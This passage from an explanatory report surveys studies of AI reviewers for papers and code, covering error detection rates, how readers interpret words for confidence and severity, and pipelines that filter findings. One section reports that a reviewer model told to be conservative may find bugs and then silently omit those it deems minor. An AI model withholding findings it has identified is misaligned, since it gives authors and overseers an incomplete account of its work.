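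Bianchi and colleagues' checker, built on GPT-5, did much better seven months later. One model call looks for objective mistakes. Another discards those it judges false and marks some of the rest as potentially substantive, meaning they could change results, alter their interpretation or mislead a typical reader. The researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263. They chose only papers with at least one flag marked substantive, so precision may differ in other papers. The false flags came mostly from unusual notation and faulty text conversion. In one paper, the conversion lost a square root sign, which made a correct convergence rate look wrong.

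Three studies planted errors in papers and counted how many of the errors various systems found. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, used papers from eight subjects, including genomics and econometrics. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, used psychology papers. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. They also ran each system on clean copies to count wrong objections. Their own reviewer, Skepthical, retrieves cited papers and runs code to check claims.

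| Study | Papers | Best system | Known or planted errors found | Objections judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 83 | o3 | 21% | 94% matched no known error |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 5 for recall, 60 for precision | GPT-5 checker | 60% | 17% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 24 | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 72% | Not measured |
| Litvak | 10 | GPT-5.5 | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 15 | Skepthical | 71% | 3% |
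| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 15 | GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions | 81% | 13% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. In two of the 2026 studies, language models wrote the errors, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that other models may detect such errors easily. Litvak made the task harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. Seven of the 100 errors, all deletions, went undetected by every system. In one paper, Litvak removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the possibility that some were unreported.

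The best recent figure on natural errors comes from Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*. They tested the tool, PAT, on 29 errors in equations and proofs from SPOT. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them, and PAT, which divides a paper into segments and spends more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7%. Jayaram and colleagues compare these figures with o3's 21.1%, though they note that they graded answers more leniently. The comparison also exaggerates progress because 21.1% was o3's recall across all types of error. On equations and proofs, o3 had already found 62.6% when allowed four attempts.

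### Does confidence track correctness?

Son and colleagues found that most models' confidence estimates clustered near zero and were only weakly related to how often the models found an error within four attempts. They regard this as a sign of unreliability. But the rate of finding known errors measures recall, so the comparison does not show whether the more confident objections were more often right. About 6% of the best model's objections matched a known error, so very low confidence may have been appropriate.

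Models can also be too confident when they judge whole papers. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) tested how well nine models predicted the ratings papers had received. Their stated confidence was mostly between 0.7 and 1.0, whether the prediction was close or far off. Reading the full text instead of the abstract made them more confident, but large errors remained. If confidence labels on individual objections varied as little as these did for overall ratings, they would be of little use for choosing which objections to check.

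The type of objection may be a better guide. Across the stronger systems in Zubeldia and colleagues' study, 30% of mathematical objections to clean astrophysics papers and 67% of those to machine learning papers were false, compared with 3% of objections about general issues such as inconsistencies. However, Skepthical's own mathematics module judged the mathematical objections, and it could be wrong. The 67% is also hard to reconcile with the results of Bianchi and colleagues, who had people check the flags. Just over half of their checker's flags were mathematical. If the flags for the 60 papers had the same mix, at most about 31% of the mathematical ones could have been false, even if every false flag was mathematical.

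Agreement with a human reviewer is a weak sign that an AI reviewer's objection is correct. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 82–86% of the AI criticisms correct, depending on the model, compared with 92% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst-rated. AI criticisms were correct 84.4% of the time when a human had raised the same point and 81.8% when no human had, which is not a significant difference. An editor who ignored every AI objection that no human shared would therefore discard many correct ones.

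Another approach is to check the factual premise behind a criticism. In an example from *PremiseCheck* (2026), a reviewer complained that a paper had no summary of its takeaways. The system gave this premise a probability of 0.04, and the authors replied that each experiment section ended with such a summary. In a set of reviews of language-processing papers, 4.8% of comments contained a factual error, and the 5% that the system rated most suspect contained errors two to three times as often as a random selection. At least 85% of the flagged comments still had no factual error, so the score can help identify comments to check but isn't enough to justify deleting one.

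### Major and minor comments

Experts agree much less about how serious a criticism is than about whether it is correct. In Kim and colleagues' study, pairs of scientists who rated the same criticism agreed on its correctness 86% of the time and on its significance, rated on a three-level scale, 60% of the time. A model that matched one scientist's severity labels perfectly would therefore still disagree with another scientist on about 40% of criticisms.

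When severity was reduced to two levels, the checker and the people in Bianchi and colleagues' study agreed on 225 of the 263 confirmed mistakes. The checker marked 76 as substantive and the people marked 86, with 62 in common. Compared with the people, the checker therefore overstated the severity of 14 mistakes and understated that of 24, whereas the usual complaint about AI reviewers is that they exaggerate small problems.

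The complaint that AI reviewers overemphasize minor issues has good support from a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, which added one AI review to each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors and from the people who judged the papers. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points better than human ones at identifying technical errors, but 0.38 points worse for overemphasizing minor issues. Kim and colleagues likewise list being too critical of minor issues as one of the three failings behind most of the incorrect AI criticisms.

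The two results are compatible, because a reviewer can label every minor issue correctly and still overemphasize them by including too many. Kim and colleagues limited each AI review to five criticisms, while the human reviews had no limit and averaged 8.8. The correct AI criticisms scored between 1.53 and 1.61 for significance on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.39 for the best-rated humans. The limit probably raised the AI scores, because a reviewer that has to choose five points is likely to drop the trivial ones, although Kim and colleagues consider it a stricter test for the AI.

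The minor points are also not mainly complaints about prose. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that every model it tested criticized writing quality less often than human reviewers, by 5 to 12 percentage points.

Severity labels seem to separate comments that reflect a paper's quality from comments that don't. Nguyen and colleagues compared strong and weak conference papers, using citations, awards and review scores as rough measures of quality. GPT-5.5 gave the weaker paper more "moderate" comments in 91% of pairs and more "major" comments in 78%. The number of "minor" comments was little related to quality. Readers who want an overall impression of a paper can therefore ignore the minor comments, but the results give no reason to trust a major comment more than a moderate one.

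Zubeldia and colleagues also graded their planted errors by severity, and most systems found more of the severe ones. But the severity levels, "subtle", "clear" and "blatant", describe how noticeable an error is at least as much as how much harm it does. A subtle slip may invalidate a proof, while an obvious error, such as percentages in a table that add up to more than 100, may be only a typo. The three strongest systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors.

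### What authors made of wrong and trivial points

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) had its first large trial before the deadline for STOC 2026, a conference on theoretical computer science. Authors chose whether to take part, and the committee that judged the papers never saw the feedback (Woodruff, *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*). PAT listed potential mistakes separately from minor corrections and typos (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025, *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*). A similar trial followed at ICML, a machine learning conference.

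Of the 124 STOC authors whose answers Jayaram and colleagues report, 92.7% found the feedback very or mostly helpful but only 55.8% said it was mostly or entirely factual, so at least a third found it helpful without finding it mostly factual. Common complaints included PDF parsing problems and false claims that a proof was wrong. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff say that authors were experts, so they filtered out the noise and used the rest as a starting point for their own checks.

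Some authors benefited a lot from this filtering. PAT found theoretical gaps that took more than an hour to fix for 11.6% of the STOC respondents and for 35.4% of the ICML respondents whose papers included theory. Authors who answer a survey may be more enthusiastic than those who don't. Reports of the ICML trial also differ on how many were satisfied. Jayaram and colleagues say that 90.7% found the feedback very or mostly helpful, while *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, gives the figure as 73.3%. NeurIPS (2026) and ICLR have since also offered PAT to their authors.

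At AAAI-26, by contrast, the people deciding which papers to accept could read the AI reviews, so a false objection could in principle hurt a paper's chances as well as take its author time to dismiss. Respondents rated the AI reviews slightly worse than human ones on technical errors (by 0.22 points) and on wrong or unhelpful suggestions (by 0.11). In written comments, some said the length of the reviews created extra work. Even so, 53.9% considered the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Only 13.8% of respondents said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

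Nguyen and colleagues put OpenAIReview online and recorded 407 upvotes and 283 downvotes on its comments. A language model then sorted the downvotes by likely reason. It attributed 38.5% to false objections, 17.3% to trivial points and 15.2% to unreasonable requests for detail. Another 22.3% of the downvotes were on comments that were correct. The results show why people object to comments, but users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, so the results don't show how many comments were bad.

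### One flag from label to repair

Bianchi and colleagues' checker found a mistake in Corollary 5 of a 2023 paper on collaborative filtering, a method for recommending products. The mistake was to infer that the product of two matrices was positive semidefinite because both matrices were. A matrix *M* is positive semidefinite if *x*ᵀ*Mx* is at least zero for every vector *x*. The checker correctly flagged the inference as invalid in general but labelled the mistake "minor", whereas the human reviewer considered it substantive.

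An author could confirm by hand that it is a mistake to assume the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite. Let *A* have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and let *B* have the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4). Both are positive semidefinite, but for *x* = (1, −1), the value of *x*ᵀ*ABx* is −1. Deciding how much the mistake matters takes longer, because the author has to check what the rest of the argument requires. The checker noted that the determinant of the product is still the product of the determinants, so if the argument requires only a nonnegative determinant, a sentence may repair it. If it requires the product to be positive semidefinite, the corollary may be false.

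Bianchi and colleagues' checker costs less than $0.50 per paper, but they did not time these steps. The other studies give rough times. PAT took about 30 minutes per paper at ICML, during which the author could do something else. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent 469 hours on about 3,870 ratings, or just over seven minutes each, including the time to get to know the paper.

| Step | What happens to Corollary 5 | Rough time |
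|---|---|---|
| The checker reads the paper | It flags the false statement as minor | 30 minutes of waiting |
| The author judges the flag | A small example confirms it, and the author looks at where the paper uses the result | 7 minutes |
| The author repairs the paper | One sentence, or a new argument | A few minutes to several hours |

The last step can be slow even when the mathematics is easy. One STOC author said an "easily fixable" error took two hours to write up.

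An author who trusted the "minor" label might never reach the second step. In the 60 papers that Bianchi and colleagues checked, the flags that the checker had not marked as substantive included 24 substantive mistakes. There were between 187 and 240 such flags, depending on how many of the false flags it had marked as substantive. At seven minutes per flag, an author checking them all would find about one substantive mistake an hour. That is probably worthwhile for someone about to publish a theorem, particularly since they would also find several smaller mistakes in that hour.

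GPT-5.5, the best system in Litvak's test, produced a longer list, with 512 findings on ten papers. Judging them all at the same speed would take about six hours per paper, and few authors would do that the week before a deadline. Most would have to rely on the labels instead, including any as wrong as the one on Corollary 5.

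## How readers understand words for confidence and severity

An author who relies on a reviewer's labels has to know what the reviewer means by them. If the reviewer calls an objection "possible" to mean that it has a 30% chance of being right, the author may take the word to mean 10%, or 70%.

### One phrase, many numbers

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board that approved the estimate, had meant about 65%, but the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

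If a reviewer used the phrase for a flaw worth 40 minutes, its readers could split in the same way. The earlier figures put the threshold for checking such a flaw at 0.5, so a reader who took the phrase to mean 80% would sensibly check the flaw, and one who took it to mean 20% would sensibly skip it.

Kent proposed five terms with fixed odds, from "almost certain" (about 93%) and "probable" (75%) down to "almost certainly not" (7%). He wanted "possible" to have no odds and to mean only that something was neither certain nor impossible and that nobody could say more. But others in the same trade used the words differently. Kent reckoned that aerial photograph interpreters used "possible" to mean something closer to his "probable", and "probable" to mean something closer to his "almost certain".

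Kent notes in a footnote to his essay that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but a writer who calls it "improbable" will probably sound more dismissive than intended. The assistant with the hospital script faces this problem. Its objection to the date is worth raising at 30%, but "the date is unlikely to be wrong" sounds like a reason not to check. Writing "there is a 30% chance that the date is wrong" makes it clearer that the reader has reason to open the protocol.

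Readers interpret some words more consistently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a synthesis of 20 studies, covering 52 expressions, that found broad agreement between populations about most of them. The notable exception was "possible", which is a natural word for a doubtful objection. The paper also notes that individuals still vary widely, so the agreement is presumably between group averages. An early survey of intelligence staff, which Wark describes in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, likewise found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents and much disagreement about other expressions.

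### Numbers beside the words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines its probability words in a table, where "very likely" means a chance above 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study published in 2014 of how the public reads these words. Almost 11,000 people, in 25 samples and 17 languages, read eight sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probability the writers meant. In every sample, the estimates were closer to 50% than the writers intended.

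Half of the participants saw the words and could consult the table. The others saw the range in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that printing the ranges raised the rate of correct readings from 27% to 40%. Most answers therefore still fell outside the range, even when it was printed. Budescu told them that people's own views about the climate may have influenced their answers.

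The panel's ranges are also confusing because "likely" means anything above 66%, which includes everything "very likely". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar test with the US intelligence community's current standard, whose ranges do not overlap. They gave 924 people eight sentences from intelligence reports and asked for the lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant.

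| Where the official range appeared | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a box, when the cursor was over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Overlap here is the width of the part two ranges share, divided by the total width they cover together. Someone who answers 1–15% when the official range is 5–20% has an overlap of 10/19, or 53%.

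Only 47% of the people with a link opened the table, and they did so for about two of the eight sentences. Codex and Anthropic's review service both explain their labels in documentation, which is like putting a table behind a link. Many developers will never look there, so a short definition beside each label would probably help more. However, these experiments measured only whether people could report what the writer meant, which is easy when the answer is in brackets, and not whether they made better decisions.

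A tool's developers could also define the words to suit their readers. Budescu describes definitions based on how Americans said they used the same four terms. About 40% of Australian and British participants' answers matched these definitions, compared with 26% for the panel's own definitions. Printing the numbers improved the match by about as much.

### Doubt or tact

The meaning of a probability word also depends on what it describes. Weber and Hilton reported in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990) that people's interpretations shifted with how severe and how common they thought an event was. A patient may take "you probably have cancer" to mean a higher probability than "you probably have a cold". Weber and Hilton suggested that worrying events draw people's attention to higher probabilities.

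Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), proposed that patients hear "possibly" as politeness. They asked 810 people in France to imagine a doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and to imagine the same for deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, and then said whether the doctor was unsure or trying to break the news tactfully. The table gives the average of the probabilities that participants rated as the best match.

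| Condition | Participants who heard tact | Best match, if they heard doubt | Best match, if they heard tact | Best match, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 17% | 57% | 71% | 59% |
| Deafness | 60% | 55% | 74% | 67% |

Severity made little difference among people who attributed the same motive to the doctor. Most of the gap between 59% and 67% arose because more people thought the doctor was being tactful about the worse news. If only 17% had thought so for "possible deafness", the average would have been about 58%, slightly lower than for insomnia. However, participants chose the doctor's motive after rating the probabilities, so some may have settled on a high number first and then picked tact to explain it.

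Severity also had a small effect compared with the differences between people. It moved the average by 8 percentage points, while individual answers had a standard deviation of more than 30. A shift of 8 points rarely matters much to a reader. If a flaw worth 40 minutes has a 45% chance of being real and the reader takes it for 53%, the reader loses three minutes on average by checking it. But a reader who takes "possible" to mean 20% when the reviewer meant 70% will skip a check that would have saved 12 minutes.

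Readers may also take "possibly" and "probably" to mean a higher probability when the statement is a criticism. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2005), in *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face*, gave 112 business students neutral statements, such as a forecast of a snowstorm, and unwelcome ones, such as "You have made a big mistake". The median best-matching probability for "possibly" was 55% in the neutral statements and 74% in the unwelcome ones. For "probably", it was 66% and 85%. The unwelcome statements all began with "you" or "your" and none of the neutral ones did, so some of the difference may come from the statements themselves. Still, "you have possibly made a big mistake" is very similar to what a reviewer has to tell an author.

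### "This may invalidate the result"

Suppose the assistant tells the hospital analyst that selecting patients by visit date "may invalidate the result", meaning a 30% chance. Because the remark criticises the analyst's work and describes serious harm, the analyst could well take "may" as politeness and understand something like 70%. The misunderstanding does no harm if the analyst then checks the protocol, which was worth doing even at 30%, but it does if the analyst feels sure enough to rewrite the script without checking.

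Readers can also make the opposite mistake and hear tact as doubt. Bonnefon and Villejoubert describe a subordinate who is certain that a superior has made a mistake but says so tentatively, to avoid being rude. The superior hears real doubt and changes nothing. A reviewer that softens all its comments could mislead authors in the same way. A developer can't fix this by choosing a stronger or weaker word, because some readers will hear doubt and others tact in the same sentence.

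"May" also leaves unclear what the assistant is unsure about. The assistant might be unsure whether the date is wrong, or sure that the date is wrong but unsure whether the results would change much. "There is a 30% chance that the study needs diagnosis dates, and if it does, every number in the report changes" states the probability and the harm separately.

Giving a number doesn't entirely remove the problem. According to *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, people who assumed that a speaker was being polite or cautious adjusted numerical statements upwards as well as verbal ones. Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, found that context changed people's sense of how certain an event was even when experts had given a numerical forecast. A severity label may therefore affect how readers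 interpret a confidence label, so that "critical" makes an adjacent "30%" feel larger.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to AI reviewers. People may not expect tact from a machine, in which case they would take its "possibly" more literally. But they may have learned from chatbots that machines are overly polite.

### What people infer from a model's wording

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had people read a model's explanation of an answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. They compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, taken from its token probabilities. Their main measure of how well each separated right answers from wrong ones was the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The three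 models' confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but readers' estimates scored only about 0.6. The explanations left out most of the information in the models' probabilities about which answers were likely to be wrong.

A second experiment used explanations of three lengths, each opening with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People were more confident when the wording was surer, but also when the explanation was longer, even though longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A doubtful objection usually needs more explanation than a typo, so its length may make readers trust it more than they should. A reviewer can reduce this effect by using the extra words for things the reader can check, such as the line of code and the section of the protocol that would settle the question.

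People were better at judging the answers when the wording matched the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated this by keeping only the cases in which the two matched, so they simulated a model that words its confidence accurately rather than testing one. On multiple-choice questions, the matched wording did not improve the accuracy of people's own answers. This may be because they knew too little to find a better answer. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. An author usually knows much more about the work under review than these people knew about the questions.

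In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied what people do after reading a hedge. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of the questions came with an answer from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For some participants, half of the answers carried a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". These participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of hedge may be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better.

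The system in this experiment hedged right and wrong answers alike, so its hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong. They helped by making people less willing to accept what the system told them. In a review, the same effect could lead authors to miss real flaws. Someone who doubts an answer to a medical question still needs an answer and may look elsewhere, but someone who doubts an objection can leave the work as it is. Microsoft's design guidance recommends first-person hedges, such as "I am 60% confident that", but warns that such measures can backfire and should be tested with a product's actual users.

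Percentages can be ambiguous too. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who used AI chatbots. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One assumed that a very confident system had already double-checked its answer, so further checking was unnecessary. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Readers could misread an AI reviewer's "80% confidence" label in similar ways, particularly if the finding contains several claims. "80% likely that this filter drops valid patients" is harder to misread.

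Most of the eight preferred percentages to "high" and "low", but Warren and colleagues' main experiment suggests that no such label has much influence by itself. They showed each of 5,151 people a single chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some saw a high or low confidence label, and others saw a percentage (85% or 30%), a list of sources, or a list of sources with a sentence that expressed confidence or advised them to double-check. These indicators slightly affected people's opinion of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. A reader who checks a finding will likewise have little further use for its label. The label has to be useful earlier, when the reader decides whether to check, and the experiment did not measure that decision.

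More detail may persuade people without informing them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw uncertainty marked on individual tokens agreed with the model more often and were more confident in their own answers than people who saw it marked on relations. The effect on confidence did not depend on whether the model was right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no sign that explanation style substantially changed how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy.

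When the reader is another AI system, a number is probably safer than a word. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites earlier work in which models converted probability words into numbers much as people do, except that their prior beliefs about a statement distorted the result. An AI agent that trusts its own code might therefore read "likely" as a lower probability when the word describes a bug in that code. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that models use and interpret such expressions differently from people.

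All of these experiments used answers to questions. No published experiment from 2026 or earlier seems to have given authors the same objection to their own work with the confidence worded in different ways. Such a test would be fairly cheap to run and would show whether authors read an AI reviewer's "possibly" as doubt or as tact.

### Words for severity and words for action

Researchers have paid even less attention to how readers interpret "critical", "blocking" or "nit". The security professionals who changed their own severity ratings after nine months provide only indirect evidence about readers, because they were choosing ratings rather than interpreting someone else's. Readers are unlikely to agree on a word that raters can't apply consistently, but nobody seems to have asked a large group of developers what harm they expect from a "critical" finding.

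The work on probability words suggests some likely problems with severity labels. Teams may give the same word different meanings, as the photo-interpreters did with "possible" and as some teams already do with P1. Politeness could make "nit" ambiguous. If a colleague writes "just a nit" about something that looks serious, one author may suspect tact and take the comment more seriously than the label suggests, while another will take the label at face value and skip it. A reviewer could put the consequence beside the label, as in "critical (can delete saved records)", just as numbers in brackets can be put beside probability words. This is easy and would at least let the reader notice when the label doesn't fit the harm.

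A reviewer that writes "blocking" or "fix before merging" tells the reader what to do, so the reader doesn't have to turn a probability or a grade of harm into a decision. But the reviewer has to make that decision without knowing how much trouble each choice would cause the reader, and if it gives only the instruction, the reader has no reasons to weigh when deciding whether to follow it.

The verb can convey some of the reviewer's confidence, though. In the hospital script, "fix before sending the report" is reasonable for the filter that is 90% likely to be faulty. "Check before sending the report" suits the date better, because the analyst should first find out whether anything is wrong with it.

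A reviewer can also give a recommendation and a probability together, as in the game about paying for protection. For example, a reviewer could write, "Check the protocol before sending the report. There is about a 30% chance that the study needs diagnosis dates, and if it does, every number changes." For a misspelt column label, "typo" is enough.

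## Reporting every finding and filtering afterwards

People interpret labels differently, but a second program can act on them before anyone reads the review. The first step lists every finding with an estimated confidence and severity. The second step checks the findings, merges duplicates, ranks the results and drops the weak ones. Before applying a threshold, it can gather more evidence than the first step had, for example by opening other files or running the code.

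ByteDance's review system uses this design. One model looks for breaches of a set of review rules, another accepts or rejects each resulting comment, and a last stage groups similar comments (*BitsAI-CR*, 2025). In Anthropic's service for reviewing pull requests, several agents search at once, each for a different kind of problem, before the verification step. According to Anthropic, a review takes 20 minutes and costs $15–25 on average, and the cost depends partly on how many findings need verifying. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, but it does not report how many of those comments were right.

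### What a second step can gain

A verifier can only judge what the finder reports. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) describes a system in which a scanner probes a web application for security holes and a language model judges each suspected hole from the application's response, and points out that the system can't find more holes than the scanner does. If a finder reports 80% of the real flaws and the verifier keeps 90% of those, the reader learns of 72% of the real flaws.

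Consider again the reviewer with 100 findings, of which ten have a probability of 0.9, 30 have 0.4 and 60 have 0.05. Suppose a verifier keeps 90% of the real findings and drops 80% of the false ones, whatever their original probability. (These rates are invented.)

| What the reader receives | Real flaws | False objections |
|---|---|---|
| Top two groups, unverified | 21 | 19 |
| All groups, unverified | 24 | 76 |
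| All groups, verified | 21.6 | 15.2 |
| Top two groups, verified | 18.9 | 3.8 |

A finding from the bottom group that survives verification still has only a 19% chance of being real. This is just below the 21% threshold for a flaw like the one in the hospital script, so the second step should drop it. The second step can do this only if it receives the finder's confidence and combines it with its own verdict.

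Verifying the top two groups loses about two real flaws and spares the reader 15 false objections. Using the hospital figures of ten minutes for a check and 20 for a false alarm, this is worthwhile if catching a flaw saves less than about 227 minutes. The gain depends on the verifier having new evidence, because a second step that looked only at the finder's confidence would just apply a cut-off the finder could have applied itself.

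### Asking the finder for everything

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* warns that an old review prompt can make a better model appear worse at finding bugs. Opus 4.8 had higher precision and recall than earlier models in Anthropic's internal tests. But given an instruction like "be conservative" or "only report high-severity issues", the model may study the code just as thoroughly, find the bugs and then leave out those it considers too minor. Measured recall then falls, although the model's ability to find bugs has improved. Flores and Vijay gave the same explanation for the missing critical findings in their test of the model.

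In its guide, Anthropic recommends telling the model to report every issue, including uncertain and minor ones, with a confidence level and an estimated severity so that a separate step can rank and filter them. Anthropic says the same prompt can be used without the second step, but then the reader receives the whole list. It also says that moving the confidence filter out of the first step "often helps", but gives no figures.

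If one pass has to both find and filter problems, the guide advises stating a concrete bar instead of using words like "important". Its example asks for any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result, and leaves out only matters of style or naming. The hospital assistant would then flag the date, because an error there could make the whole report misleading. This bar sets the kind of harm but not how likely it must be, so a model could still withhold the date if it put the chance of an error at only 30%. A developer may want to add a minimum probability, such as one in five.

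The guides for newer models mostly repeat this advice, in full in *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* and briefly in *Prompting Claude Opus 5*. But the Opus 5 guide also tells developers to remove instructions and older software that add separate verification steps, because the model already checks its own work and the extra steps waste tokens. It does not explain how this fits with filtering findings in a separate pass. It may mean that the second pass should decide which findings are worth a reader's time, without repeating the finder's checks. A developer would have to test whether that works as well.

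*Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* has no section on code review. Anthropic's overview, *Prompting best practices*, doesn't list code review among the topics of the Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 guides either. This is weak evidence that the advice has lapsed, because the overview also omits code review from its summary of the Opus 4.8 guide. The overview tells developers to retest any technique that names a specific model before applying it to another.

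### Settings that trade coverage for confidence

An early version of this tradeoff appeared in CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that wrote critiques of code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, combined it with a search. The search forced the model to quote a passage and comment on it, sampled four continuations, kept the best two and repeated this for four rounds. From the resulting 28 critiques, it chose the one with the highest value of

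*r* + *λn*

Here *r* is a score from a model trained to predict human ratings, *n* is the number of quoted passages, and *λ* is a setting that rewards longer critiques. McAleese and colleagues tried four values of *λ*, which gave critiques averaging two to five passages. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more nits and invented bugs. They did not know which balance would be best for their purpose, helping people rate a model's answers for training.

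People who edited CriticGPT's critiques achieved a better balance than the model did at any setting. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they were acting mainly as a filter. But writing a critique took them a median of about 50 minutes, which is far too slow for most code reviews. The code samples were also short, and models have improved greatly since.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar setting for reviews that developers run themselves. At low and medium effort, it reports only its highest-confidence findings. From high to max effort, it covers more and may include less certain findings. A developer who raises the effort because the code matters therefore also lowers the confidence threshold for reporting, and can expect more false objections.

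The prompt sets this balance in OpenAI's reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5.1-Codex had better precision and recall than GPT-5. They also varied how much computation the reviewer could use, testing it on issues that people had already confirmed. A small amount was enough to catch a large share of the serious issues, and more computation mostly improved calibration and reduced false alarms, which is part of a verifier's job. The test could not show whether any new findings from extra computation were correct, since it included only known issues.

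More effort did not make the whole review better in a vendor's test of Opus 5. CodeRabbit's *Claude Opus 5 review* (2026) tested the model on about 100 known issues from open-source pull requests and counted comments after CodeRabbit's own verification and filtering. At extra-high effort, 39.3% of Opus 5's confident, actionable comments were on target, compared with 35.2% for CodeRabbit's usual mix of models. But these comments caught only 55.2% of the issues, compared with 61.1% for the mix. Opus 5 also produced about four times as many nitpicks, so its precision across all comments was lower, at 28.6% compared with 32.8%. At default effort, it found the most issues when all comment types were counted, but only 26.4% of its comments were on target. The default setting also used a different reviewer profile, so effort may not explain the whole difference.

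### Uber's scoring stage

Uber uses a separate model to score comments. *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) describes a system in which three assistants look for bugs, security flaws and breaches of Uber's coding conventions. A second prompt gives each comment a confidence score. The system drops comments below a threshold that Uber sets separately for each assistant, programming language and category of comment. It then merges overlapping comments and removes whole categories that developers have rarely found useful, such as complaints about readability.

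A single threshold is too strict for some flaws and too lax for others. Setting a separate threshold for each category partly solves this, because Uber can be more permissive about missing error handling than about logging. But separate thresholds can't distinguish between two bugs in the same category when one is much more harmful. Dropping whole categories is cruder still, because it discards important findings along with the rest.

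When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the comments, scoring them with OpenAI's o4-mini-high gave the best F1 score, 4.5 points higher than scoring them with GPT-4.1. A finder's own confidence may be a poor substitute for a second model's score. In Bond and Ketkar (2026), *Building uReview, Uber's Multi-Agent Code Review Engine*, Ketkar says that the model "doesn't know that it's wrong" and always sounds completely sure. A second model can be overconfident too, but Uber can adjust its thresholds to match how developers respond.

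In 2025, engineers who rated uReview's comments marked 75% of them as useful, and Uber counted about 65% of all comments as addressed. By 2026 the system was posting around 25,000 comments a week, with 67% addressed, but only about 10% received feedback. Uber measured the 2025 addressed rate indirectly, by rerunning the reviewer five times on the final code and counting a comment as addressed if no run repeated it. If the reviewer would make a certain false objection in only one run out of five, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of the five runs repeated it, even if the developer changed nothing. The 65% may therefore include some false objections that developers ignored.

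Neither account gives the share of real flaws that the filters remove. As with the drug alerts, a high acceptance rate can hide these losses.

### When the filter drops real bugs

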